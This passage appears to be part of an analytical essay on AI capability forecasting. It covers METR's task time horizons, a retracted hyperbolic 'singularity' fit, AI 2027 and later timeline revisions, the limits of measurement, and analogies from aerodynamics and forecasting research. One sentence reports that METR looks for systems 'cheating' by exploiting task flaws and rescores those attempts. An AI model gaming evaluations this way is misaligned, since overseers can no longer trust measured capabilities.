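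METR hires professionals to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can and times them. AI systems attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's results that shows its chance of success falling as tasks take people longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon isn't a sharp cutoff. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

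The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR times people who come to each task without background knowledge, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who knew the project well might need much less time. A horizon of eight hours therefore doesn't mean a system can do a day's work in an ordinary job.

### Why a faster trend need not end in a date

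In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, reached one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes nine months later. The horizon doubled every 196 days over the full series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

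Each of those doubling times is about two thirds of the one before. A careless forecaster could treat them as the lengths of successive doublings and assume the pattern continues. All the remaining doublings together would then have taken about half a year, and the horizon would have become infinite around the end of July 2026.

The inference is mistaken because the three periods overlap, so a single change of pace can produce all three numbers. Suppose the horizon doubled every 375 days from the start of 2019 to the end of 2023, and every 89 days in 2024 and 2025. The average doubling time is then 196 days over the full seven years, 119 days from the start of 2023, and 89 days from the start of 2024. Growth in this example is exponential both before and after the change, and neither exponential has a critical time. METR fits lines to the data instead of counting doublings, but overlapping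 periods affect fitted lines in much the same way.

A single change in the growth rate has a plausible cause. Around 2024, AI companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. Spending on one part of a budget can rise very fast while that part is small, but not for long after it becomes large.

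Part of the speed-up also comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's older set of tasks and 89 days on the new one. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line steeper even though the models are the same.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It reanalyses results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's trend since 2024 begins in that easier range, with GPT-4o at about 5 minutes. Above that range, the horizon rose from one hour for Claude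 3.7 Sonnet to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling every 113 days. This is slower than 89 days but still much faster than 196, so the easier range explains only some of the acceleration.

METR also tested a hyperbola on models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than either the hyperbola or a straight line.

### Five dates from one set of data

Soon after METR measured GPT-5, a user of LessWrong reached the opposite result. Valentin2026 (2025), in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, fitted the horizons with

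H = K / (t* - t)^q

where H is the time horizon and K is a constant. This is the usual hyperbola, with q in place of 1/e. Valentin2026 chose q by hand, let the computer find the best t* for each value, and also worked out how long before t* the horizon would pass one month.

| Assumed q | Critical time | From a one-month horizon to t* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days |
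| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days |

Even with q = 1, the reported error was only a third of the exponential's, and it kept falling as q rose. Valentin2026 nevertheless stopped at q = 3 for two reasons. Such exponents are usually close to 1 in physics, and Nikola Jurkovic of METR had made a remark that Valentin2026 took to mean that an AI able to do month-long tasks could do any human intellectual work. If so, t* should fall within a few months of the date when AI can do month-long tasks. Jurkovic evidently replied in a comment under the post that he had not meant this.

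The dates are spaced roughly evenly because, on any hyperbola, the time left is q divided by the current growth rate. An exponential fitted to the same data grows at 1.84 a year, and 1 divided by 1.84 is 0.54 years, or 198 days. Subtracting 198 days from the first date in the table, twice 198 from the second, and so on gives five dates between 25 March and 22 April 2025. Each forecast therefore combines a growth rate for the spring of 2025, which came from the data, with an assumed q, which adds about six and a half months per unit.

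Higher values of q also fitted better, so the fit was moving towards an exponential, even if the forecaster stopped at q = 3. With q = 100, the curve would be almost exponential, with t* 54 years away and the growth rate changing by only about 2% in a year.

Another user, gjm, soon showed that the hyperbola's reported advantage over the exponential was an error in any case. The program had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. Missing by half is an error of an hour on a two-hour horizon but a minute on a two-minute one, so a fit to the horizons themselves depends mostly on the longest. A fit to the logarithms counts both misses equally, which makes it somewhat less accurate on long horizons and more accurate on short ones. The program then compared the curves by their errors in hours, which only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimise.

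When gjm fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the total error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2 (0.141 in gjm's first calculation). When gjm fitted the hyperbola to the logarithms of the horizons, it again did much worse than the exponential. Valentin2026 checked the correction, agreed with it and added a retraction at the top of the post, writing that the idea had "so far no experimental confirmation".

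The exponential's win in this comparison is weak evidence about the long run. gjm reported that a double-exponential curve looked almost the same on the data and had nearly the same error, although it predicts far faster growth later. An S-shaped curve, which levels off, had a lower error than either, partly because it has an extra adjustable constant. gjm therefore recommended the exponential only for short extrapolations.

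### What happened on those dates

The next important measurement shows how hard it is to choose among these curves, even near a critical time. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, three months before the critical time of the q = 2 curve. gjm's exponential gives a horizon of 5.6 hours for that date. Valentin2026's curves, recovered from the table with a working month of 167 hours, give 10 hours for q = 3 and 21 hours for q = 2. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three forecasts.

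The curve with q = 1 was easier to reject. It reached infinity on 6 November 2025, when the longest horizon METR had published was a little over two hours, for GPT-5. The curve with q = 2 reached infinity on 6 May 2026, and the one with q = 3 on 15 November 2026. Valentin2026 notes that this last date is almost the same as von Foerster's for world population.

A system with an infinite horizon would succeed at least half the time however long the task, and no known system does. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI agents completed 46% of tasks from the company's own research that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These are large gains, but the agents still succeeded less than half the time, and less often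 on the longer tasks.

Five days after the third date, METR updated its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), having added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), retelling MIT Technology Review, describes some abilities as still improving exponentially. Models did worse at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

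### A Tuesday in 2034

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, got a later date from different data. He chose five measures of AI: scores on MMLU (a general-knowledge exam), the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour (abilities that appear unexpectedly in AI systems), and the share of code that AI writes. He fitted a hyperbola to each and predicted the singularity for 18 July 2034, with a countdown displayed to the millisecond. He called the exercise "unhinged" but, like von Foerster, did the calculation properly.

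Pedersen's most useful finding is that four of the five measures have no critical time. For each measure he tried many values of t* and looked for one that fitted better than both earlier and later dates. For those four, the fit kept improving as t* moved further away, because a hyperbola with a very distant t* is nearly a straight line. A search for the best common date would have returned the last date in the search range. Only the count of papers had a best date, so that count alone determined the result. When a reader found errors in three of the exam scores, Pedersen corrected them, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

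Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerates. The claim about excitement describes the papers fairly, though a count of papers also rises when a field grows or a word becomes fashionable. The claim about constant improvement doesn't follow. Exam scores and the share of code can't exceed 100%, so neither could have run to infinity whatever AI did. Pedersen took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, and a straight line in logarithms is exponential growth. His share-of-code series has only two points, and a hyperbola of this kind can always be fitted perfectly to two points.

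### Forecasts with shrinking doublings

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, made the most influential use of an accelerating time horizon. It describes AI progress up to the end of 2027, by which time AI has automated its own development and become superintelligent. In one option in the forecast behind it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of ten times as long as the first, so if the first takes 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

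The case for such a curve is that there is no obvious limit to the length of task people can do. A good engineer, for example, can keep a project going for years. An AI system that matched people at every task length would therefore have an infinite horizon, or one too long to measure. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system is coming, the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will bend upward or that the measure will stop being useful, but it does not justify the 10% figure, or a steady bend instead of a late one.

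The option also makes the present horizon matter surprisingly little. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and the target is a task of 2,000 hours, about a working year. A system that starts with a horizon of one hour gets there in 27 months, and one that starts at one minute gets there in 33. The second system starts with a horizon sixty times shorter but arrives only six months later. With a constant doubling time of 4 months, it would arrive two years later. The blogger titotal objected to this feature in a long critique in 2025. The objection was right, because a forecast that hardly changes when its main measurement is wrong by a factor of sixty depends far less on the data than on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

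In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's time horizon for GPT-5 at the stricter success rate of 80%, which was 25 minutes. Another reader replied that AI 2027's super-exponential line reached 4 hours by the end of the year. That required more than three doublings in under five months. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had a horizon of about five hours at 50% success. Horizons at 80% are several times shorter, so the line was clearly too high.

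Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecasts that February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that figure to about 75%. They calculated that at 65%, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

By then they had replaced the original forecast with the AI Futures Model, which relates the horizon to effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) rather than to the date. On a super-exponential curve, the horizon can become infinite at a finite amount of effective compute. The first milestone they forecast was an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

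In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At 4 months per doubling, the lower horizon requirement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. He based that lower requirement on his impression of Claude Opus 4.6 rather than on a trend.

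Four months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from the horizon. They did not know which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how far the trend should bend upwards, which leads to vastly different dates. The three forecasters now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. This change answers the criticism better than another adjustment to the 10% would have.

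### The revision of November 2026

The biggest change followed a METR investigation inside Anthropic, which concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%.

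Their simple extrapolations run from July 2027 to mid-2028. For another estimate, they kept only the AI Futures Model's simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in these was February 2027, but the dates moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, the chance of the November speed-up had been less than 4%. The February date therefore comes from unlikely simulations in a model that had just failed an important test, and the group lists possible reasons for the failure.

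The evidence from Anthropic is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw the evidence and could still publish its main conclusions freely, so its estimate deserves weight, but not enough to fix a date to within a few months.

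In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He points out that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the extrapolations are much too fast. He compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real work is messier than METR's tasks. At 80% success, the horizon for OpenAI's research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart implied. This is a serious objection to treating METR's horizon as a measure of ordinary work. But OpenAI's numbers may understate the improvement if staff give harder jobs to better agents. OpenAI's success rates also vary by type of work,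 from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

None of these forecasts now depends on a quantity becoming infinite. Like Kurzweil's forecast of 2045, they predict when a threshold will be crossed, and people can disagree about the threshold as well as the speed of progress.

### Horizons too long to measure

A hyperbola differs most from an exponential close to t*, which is also where measurements of the time horizon are least reliable. In METR's January set, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

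When a strong model fails only a handful of the longest tasks, a different result on one or two of them moves its horizon a long way, which is why the range for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours. METR also looks for cheating, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the task, and its reviewers rescore those attempts where necessary. When a system has so few failures, these decisions can also move its horizon a long way.

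The measurements of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for that uncertainty throughout METR's calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

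If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time and the t* of a hyperbola stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the task could change the doubling time. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its best people, whose quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

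### The same progress on other scales

Even with perfect measurements, anyone fitting a curve would still have to choose a scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI on which each step represents an equal improvement, the way each degree Celsius represents an equal amount of warming. Without such a scale, the claim that AI is improving exponentially applies only to a particular test.

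Progress in the same models can look steady or explosive depending on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch, or 16.4 points a year since August 2025 in OpenAI's own version. This growth is close to linear, while the time horizon grew exponentially over the same period. The two trends are consistent if each doubling of the horizon adds a fixed number of index points, since the index then behaves like a logarithm of the horizon.

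The index has not risen in a straight line throughout. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's models have risen on the company's version of the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a speed-up in three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in those fields and reinforcement learning works best there, so other abilities may not have sped up as much. A steeper straight line on the index still means that the horizon grows exponentially, with a shorter doubling time. A critical time would require the index to keep bending upwards, which one change of slope can't show.

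A change of scale can also produce an infinity where nothing unusual happens, which physicists call a coordinate singularity. For example, a Mercator map puts the North Pole infinitely far from the equator, but the pole is an ordinary point on a globe. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord suggests that an infinite time horizon could be like this, meaning only that a system has become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

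A simple model shows how. Suppose a system makes fatal mistakes at random, with the same chance in every hour of a task. Its 50% horizon is then 0.693 divided by the number of such mistakes per hour. Now let better training remove one mistake per 100 hours every month:

| Month | Fatal mistakes per 100 hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.9 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 14 hours |
| 8 | 2 | 35 hours |
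| 9 | 1 | 69 hours |
| 10 | 0 | infinite |

The middle column falls in a straight line to zero. The right-hand column is an exact hyperbola with e = 1 and a critical time in month 10, even though the system improved by the same amount every month. At month 10 the system would finish any programming task of this kind, however long, but might still be unable to design a useful test or choose a good research question.

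If each month's training halved the mistakes instead, the horizon would double every month and never become infinite. To tell the two cases apart, METR would have to find out whether mistakes would reach zero or only become rarer. A system that made one fatal mistake per 100 hours would finish most 40-hour tasks without one, so METR would need many tasks that take a person several weeks, and people willing to be timed on them.

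## Why the dates fail, and where the cases differ

METR cannot yet tell whether AI systems will stop making fatal mistakes or only make them less often. Forecasters of population and output had a similar difficulty, because several curves fit their early data about equally well but reach infinity on very different dates, or never.

### Several curves through the same points

Take a quantity that follows the hyperbola

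N = 1/(1 - t/20)

with t in years, so that t* is year 20. Now draw an exponential that agrees with it in year 0 and again in year 5, when both stand at 1.33. Between those years they hardly separate. In year 2.5 the hyperbola is at 1.143 and the exponential at 1.155, a difference of 1%. In year 10 they stand at 2 and 1.8, in year 19 at 20 and 3.0, and in year 20 at infinity and 3.2.

Suppose a forecaster measures the quantity once a year from year 0 to year 5, with a typical error of 5%. She fits both kinds of curve and keeps the one that lies closer to her six measurements. If the hyperbola is the true curve, she will choose it about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. If she waits until year 10, she will be right about three times in four, and by year 15 almost always, but then only five years are left before the date. To be right 95% of the time from the first five years alone,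 she would need nearly 3,000 measurements with independent errors. Historical estimates rarely have independent errors, because they often rely on the same few sources and assumptions.

Even if she knew the curve was a hyperbola with e = 1, she could locate t* only roughly from her six measurements. About two times in three, her estimate would fall between year 17 and year 25.

Usually nobody can tell her the exponent either. All the curves below start at 1 and reach 1.33 in year 5:

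| Exponent e | Value in year 2.5 | Value in year 10 | Critical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.131 | 2.83 | Year 11.4 |
| 1 | 1.143 | 2.00 | Year 20 |
| 1/2 | 1.149 | 1.87 | Year 37.3 |
| 1/3 | 1.151 | 1.83 | Year 54.7 |
| 0 (exponential) | 1.155 | 1.78 | None |

In year 2.5 the highest and lowest values are 2% apart, well within the error of a single measurement, yet the critical times range from year 11 to never. A smaller exponent and a later date have almost the same effect on the early curve, so the data can't determine both. A forecaster who fixes the exponent gets a precise date, but most of that precision comes from the assumption. This is how one set of METR's time horizons produced five critical times.

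A theory could supply the exponent, and for landslides one partly does, because e = 1 follows from the friction model in the regime where sliding is unstable. Theories of history are much less specific. Bellina and colleagues get a critical time when they apply their model of new combinations to turning points, but not when they apply it to American patents. A patent combines technological codes, which are the categories patent offices use to classify inventions. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes, and the codes increased roughly linearly until 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time. In the model, each new turning point becomes an ingredient for the next, whereas new patents don't add codes and so don't feed back into growth. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether there is a date at all just from knowing that inventions are combinations.

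### Limits that stay hidden until late

Even a forecaster who has the right curve for the past can miss a limit that has barely begun to act. Add a ceiling K to the hyperbola with e = 1:

dN/dt = (N²/20)(1 - N/K)

The bracket is a damping term that reduces growth by a fraction N/K. If K is 100 and N starts at 1, growth is reduced by 1% at the start, by 2% when N has doubled, and by half when N reaches 50. Growth stops at N = 100.

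| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 19 | 20 | 18.9 | 13.0 |
| 20 | infinite | 184 | 27.6 |
| 21 | no meaning | 1,000 | 83 |
| 25 | no meaning | 1,000 | 100 |

Halfway to t*, the two lower curves differ from the hyperbola by at most 1.4%. With 5% errors, nobody could tell from the first ten years that there was a ceiling, let alone whether it was 100 or 1,000. But the forecast is for year 20, where the ceiling matters more than anything else in the equation.

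If the ceiling is high, though, t* is still a good estimate of when the boom ends. On a hyperbola with e = 1, the quantity reaches K times its present level when 1/K of the time between now and t* is left. A quantity with room to grow a thousandfold can therefore follow the curve until a thousandth of that time is left, while one with room only to triple must depart from it with at least a third of the time to go.

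One of the largest differences between the cases is how far each quantity can grow before it nears a limit. A slope can speed up so much that a limit on its speed need not spoil the forecast, but world population had very little room to grow. The UN's expected peak of 10.3 billion is less than four times the formula's figure for 1960, and the formula reaches that peak in 2009, about 18 years before t*. The real population left the curve even earlier, because growth starts to slow well below a ceiling.

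For AI, the room is unknown. A minimum generation time would be another hidden limit.

Some limits had no effect on past growth. If Taagepera is right about when higher incomes began to reduce births, the damping term was close to zero for almost all of the two thousand years that the 1960 formula covered.

### The infinity at Mach 1

Aerodynamics has a well-known singularity that engineers have tested from both sides. The Mach number, M, is an aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. In the late 1920s Hermann Glauert, a British aerodynamicist, published a correction for the way air compresses around a fast wing. Ludwig Prandtl had derived the same rule in Germany without publishing it. The Prandtl-Glauert rule takes the lift coefficient, a measure of lift that allows for speed and wing size, as calculated for slow flight, and multiplies it by

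1/√(1 - M²)

The multiplier is 1.67 at Mach 0.8, 3.2 at Mach 0.95 and infinite at Mach 1.

Nobody had reason to think this infinity was real, because bullets already flew faster than sound. The physicist Ernst Mach had photographed the shock wave around one in 1887. The rule assumes the wing disturbs the air only slightly and the air stays slower than sound everywhere around it. But air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it reaches the speed of sound before the aircraft does. A pocket of supersonic air forms and ends in a shock wave, where the pressure jumps. The flow then separates from the wing, and lift drops.

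The rule therefore fails well before Mach 1, and close to Mach 1 it even predicts more lift when lift is falling. Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* describes wind-tunnel tests by Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales, whose tunnel dates from 1918. At a steep angle to the air, one of their wing sections abruptly lost much of its lift at 350 miles an hour, less than half the speed of sound. The Prandtl-Glauert rule gives a gain of about 13% at that speed. In 1933 John Stack, an engineer at the American government's aeronautics laboratory at Langley, found in tests that the rule was accurate enough for most practical purposes only below the speed at which the flow breaks down.

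The speed at which the formula fails is higher for thinner wings and shallower angles, but the formula includes neither thickness nor angle, so it goes to infinity at Mach 1 for every wing. Likewise, the critical time of a growth curve is only the latest date by which its equation must fail.

An important change does occur near Mach 1. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the "sound barrier" was a real obstacle in the early days because drag rose so much, and an aircraft needs less thrust once it is past. This gives some support to reading a singularity as a regime change. But the engineers had independent reasons to expect a change at the speed of sound, which scientists had been calculating since Newton. No independent theory predicts a change for humanity in 2026 or 2047.

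On 14 October 1947 Chuck Yeager flew the Bell X-1 to Mach 1.06, and the flight was smooth. Anderson notes that the equations for flow between about Mach 0.8 and Mach 1.2 could not be solved until the 1970s, when computers became powerful enough to solve them numerically. The theory of shock waves in faster flow had existed since 1908, so theorists could calculate flow well below the speed of sound and well above it, but not in between. If a technological singularity were like this, forecasting would fail for a while and then recover, which is a weaker claim than Vinge's opaque wall. Engineers could also approach the speed of sound repeatedly in wind tunnels, whereas nobody can rerun the years before a critical time in history.

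### What forecasting competitions found

Forecasting with a hyperbola means assuming that growth will keep speeding up. In tests of ordinary forecasting, even the much milder assumption that a trend will continue in a straight line has often led to predictions of too much change.

In 1982 Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published the results of a competition between forecasting methods on 1,001 series, including company sales, national economic figures and population data. They withheld the last values of each series (6 if it was yearly, 8 if quarterly and 18 if monthly) and scored the methods on how well they predicted them. Forecasts that extended a straight line were typically too high at long range.

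Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, used the same series to test a trend that fades. They estimate the present level S and the present rise per step T, and forecast m steps ahead with

S + T(φ + φ² + ... + φ^m)

If φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line. If it is below 1, each rise is smaller than the one before. Suppose a series stands at 100 and is rising by 10 a step. After 18 steps, a straight line reaches 280, but with φ = 0.9 the forecast is 176 and never passes 190. The same kind of sum fits infinitely many doublings into twenty years, but there the waiting times shrink instead of the rises. If φ is above 1, the trend grows exponentially, which Gardner and McKenzie call "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting.

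They let the data choose φ between 0 and 1 for each series. These were the average errors, as a percentage of the actual value:

| Steps ahead | Damped trend | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| All distances | 16.2% | 18.1% |

Damping reduced the average error by about a tenth overall and an eighth at the longest range. The median errors were closer, at 8.4% and 8.8%, so part of the benefit came from avoiding a few very large errors.

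Most of the gains in accuracy came from erratic series. In a smaller sample of 111, most of the yearly series had strong trends, the method damped only about a fifth of them, and accuracy hardly changed. A rival method that damped every series did well on median error but made some extremely large errors, because its forecasts fell far below series that kept rising. The evidence therefore supports damping a trend that looks unreliable, but gives little support for assuming that every trend will fade.

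Later work mostly agrees. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) found that damping reduced error by 12% on average across eight papers and improved accuracy in all but one. The eight partly overlap, since they include both Gardner and McKenzie's paper and the original competition. Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* (2006) concludes that a damped trend applied to every series is still difficult to beat. *Why the damped trend works* reports that more elaborate procedures, which choose a separate method for each series, had not yet proved more accurate.

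None of these studies tested a hyperbola over decades, but they show that forecasters often lose accuracy just by assuming that past growth will continue. That is a reason to be suspicious of forecasts that require growth to accelerate without limit.

### When caution is conservative

Armstrong and colleagues sum up their advice as "be conservative", by which they mean that a forecast should agree with everything known about the situation. Such a forecast can still predict large change. For example, they say forecasters should not have damped Moore's law, the trend of computer performance doubling about every two years, without strong evidence that its causes had changed. They also advise against damping when a new cause is likely to strengthen the trend.

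Both sides of the argument about AI can appeal to this rule. A sceptic can say that trends usually fade, and someone who expects an explosion can say that AI doing AI research is such a new cause. How well the rule works depends on what the forecaster knows. Two of its three proponents had earlier used their forecasting principles to dismiss the UN climate panel's forecasts of dangerous warming as based on invalid methods, and temperatures have kept rising since.

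Armstrong and colleagues' advice on splitting a trend into parts is more useful here. To forecast road deaths, for example, they suggest forecasting the miles people drive and the deaths per mile separately, because miles driven have been rising while deaths per mile have been falling. They cite a study in which this method reduced error by 64% for nine series that met its conditions.

The 1960 forecast could have treated births and deaths separately in the same way, which would have revealed a limit on growth that can't be seen from the total population alone. In 1960, roughly 35 babies were born for every 1,000 people. If that rate had lasted and nobody had died, the population would have grown by 3.5% a year. Von Foerster's formula requires faster growth than this from 1998 onwards, so it could keep holding only if birth rates rose well above their 1960 level.

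Combining forecasts also tends to help, with an average gain of 16% in five studies that Armstrong and colleagues review. But a plain average fails when one forecast is a hyperbola. In the example with t* in year 20, the two curves average 11.5 in year 19, a value neither predicts, and infinity in year 20, however little the forecaster believes in the hyperbola. She has to combine the curves by giving each a probability instead.

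### The cost of forecasting too little

Caution has a cost when growth really does speed up. The official population projections of the 1960s and 1970s, for example, were too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. In 2025, it had found that both experts and superforecasters tended to underestimate progress on three other tests.

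This is a serious miss, but the programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the institute asked its question, the four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. With so few problems, solving two more or two fewer would have changed the score by 13 percentage points. The experts also disagreed with one another, as did the superforecasters, a quarter of whom expected at least 60% by 2030.

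Other forecasters did better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back on a survey of predictions for 2025. The combined forecast was about right on AI tests and too low on AI companies' revenue growth. Many of these forecasters already expected human-level AI fairly soon. But bolder assumptions can also be wrong, as the super-exponential line in AI 2027 was.

How much harm an underestimate does also depends on the decision. *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), a largely sympathetic reply to Armstrong and colleagues, describes their rule as aimed at the "average" situation. A warehouse that forecasts thousands of products can accept a few bad misses in exchange for a lower average error. A government preparing for an AI explosion faces one event, and may reasonably spend money on preparations even if it thinks the explosion is unlikely. This reason to prepare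 doesn't make an explosion more likely.

### Where the cases differ

The landslide forecasts have the best support, partly because they can be compared with many earlier collapses. The forecasts for population, output and AI each concern a single history that has never reached such a point before. A long record does not make up for this, because even two thousand years of population figures include no earlier case of a world population approaching its critical time.

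Families and AI companies, like traders, can change their behaviour, which weakens or strengthens the feedback. The best evidence for a feedback loop is therefore a direct measurement of its strength, such as testing whether a larger population still grows faster or a better AI system shortens the time to the next one. Johansen and Sornette, Roodman and others fitted curves only to the total, which is slower to show a change.

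Most people who have proposed these dates expect a regime change, and almost none expect a quantity to become infinite. Only Vinge makes the end of prediction his main claim. But a regime change can mean almost anything unless the forecaster describes the new regime. Bellina and colleagues quote one group of economists and biologists as saying that a technological singularity "could be heaven, hell, or something else altogether".

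| Quantity | Proposed mechanism | Comparable past events | Critical time or other date | What has happened | How holders read the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population (von Foerster and colleagues) | Cooperation raises births over deaths | None | 13 November 2026 | Left the curve around 1993, stood at about 8.3 billion on the day | Infinity only if growth continued, used as a warning of regime change |
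| World output (Roodman) | Output feeds more people and ideas | None, though Hanson counts two earlier jumps in growth | 2047 | Pending, with growth well below the curve | Regime change, either a boom or a crash |
| Population and share prices (Johansen and Sornette) | People and technology reinforce each other | None | 2052, give or take 10 years | Pending, with population growth already slowing | Regime change |
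| Turning points per year (Korotayev) | Each change speeds up the next | None | 2029 or 2027, depending on the list | Pending | Regime change to slower progress |
| Computing power (Kurzweil) | Technology helps to build better technology | None | No critical time, threshold in 2045 | Pending, behind his projection | Regime change, as people merge with AI |
| Greater-than-human minds (Vinge) | Better hardware, then minds that design minds | None | No critical time, expected between 2005 and 2030 | Pending | Horizon |
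| Speed of a slope | Weakening friction and growing cracks | More than 50 landslides in one study | Different for each slope | Many collapsed, others slowed down | Regime change, when the slope falls |
| Seafloor at Axial Seamount (Lei and colleagues) | Magma builds up until rock fails | Three eruptions since 1998 | Sealed until the next eruption | Pending | Regime change, when the volcano erupts |
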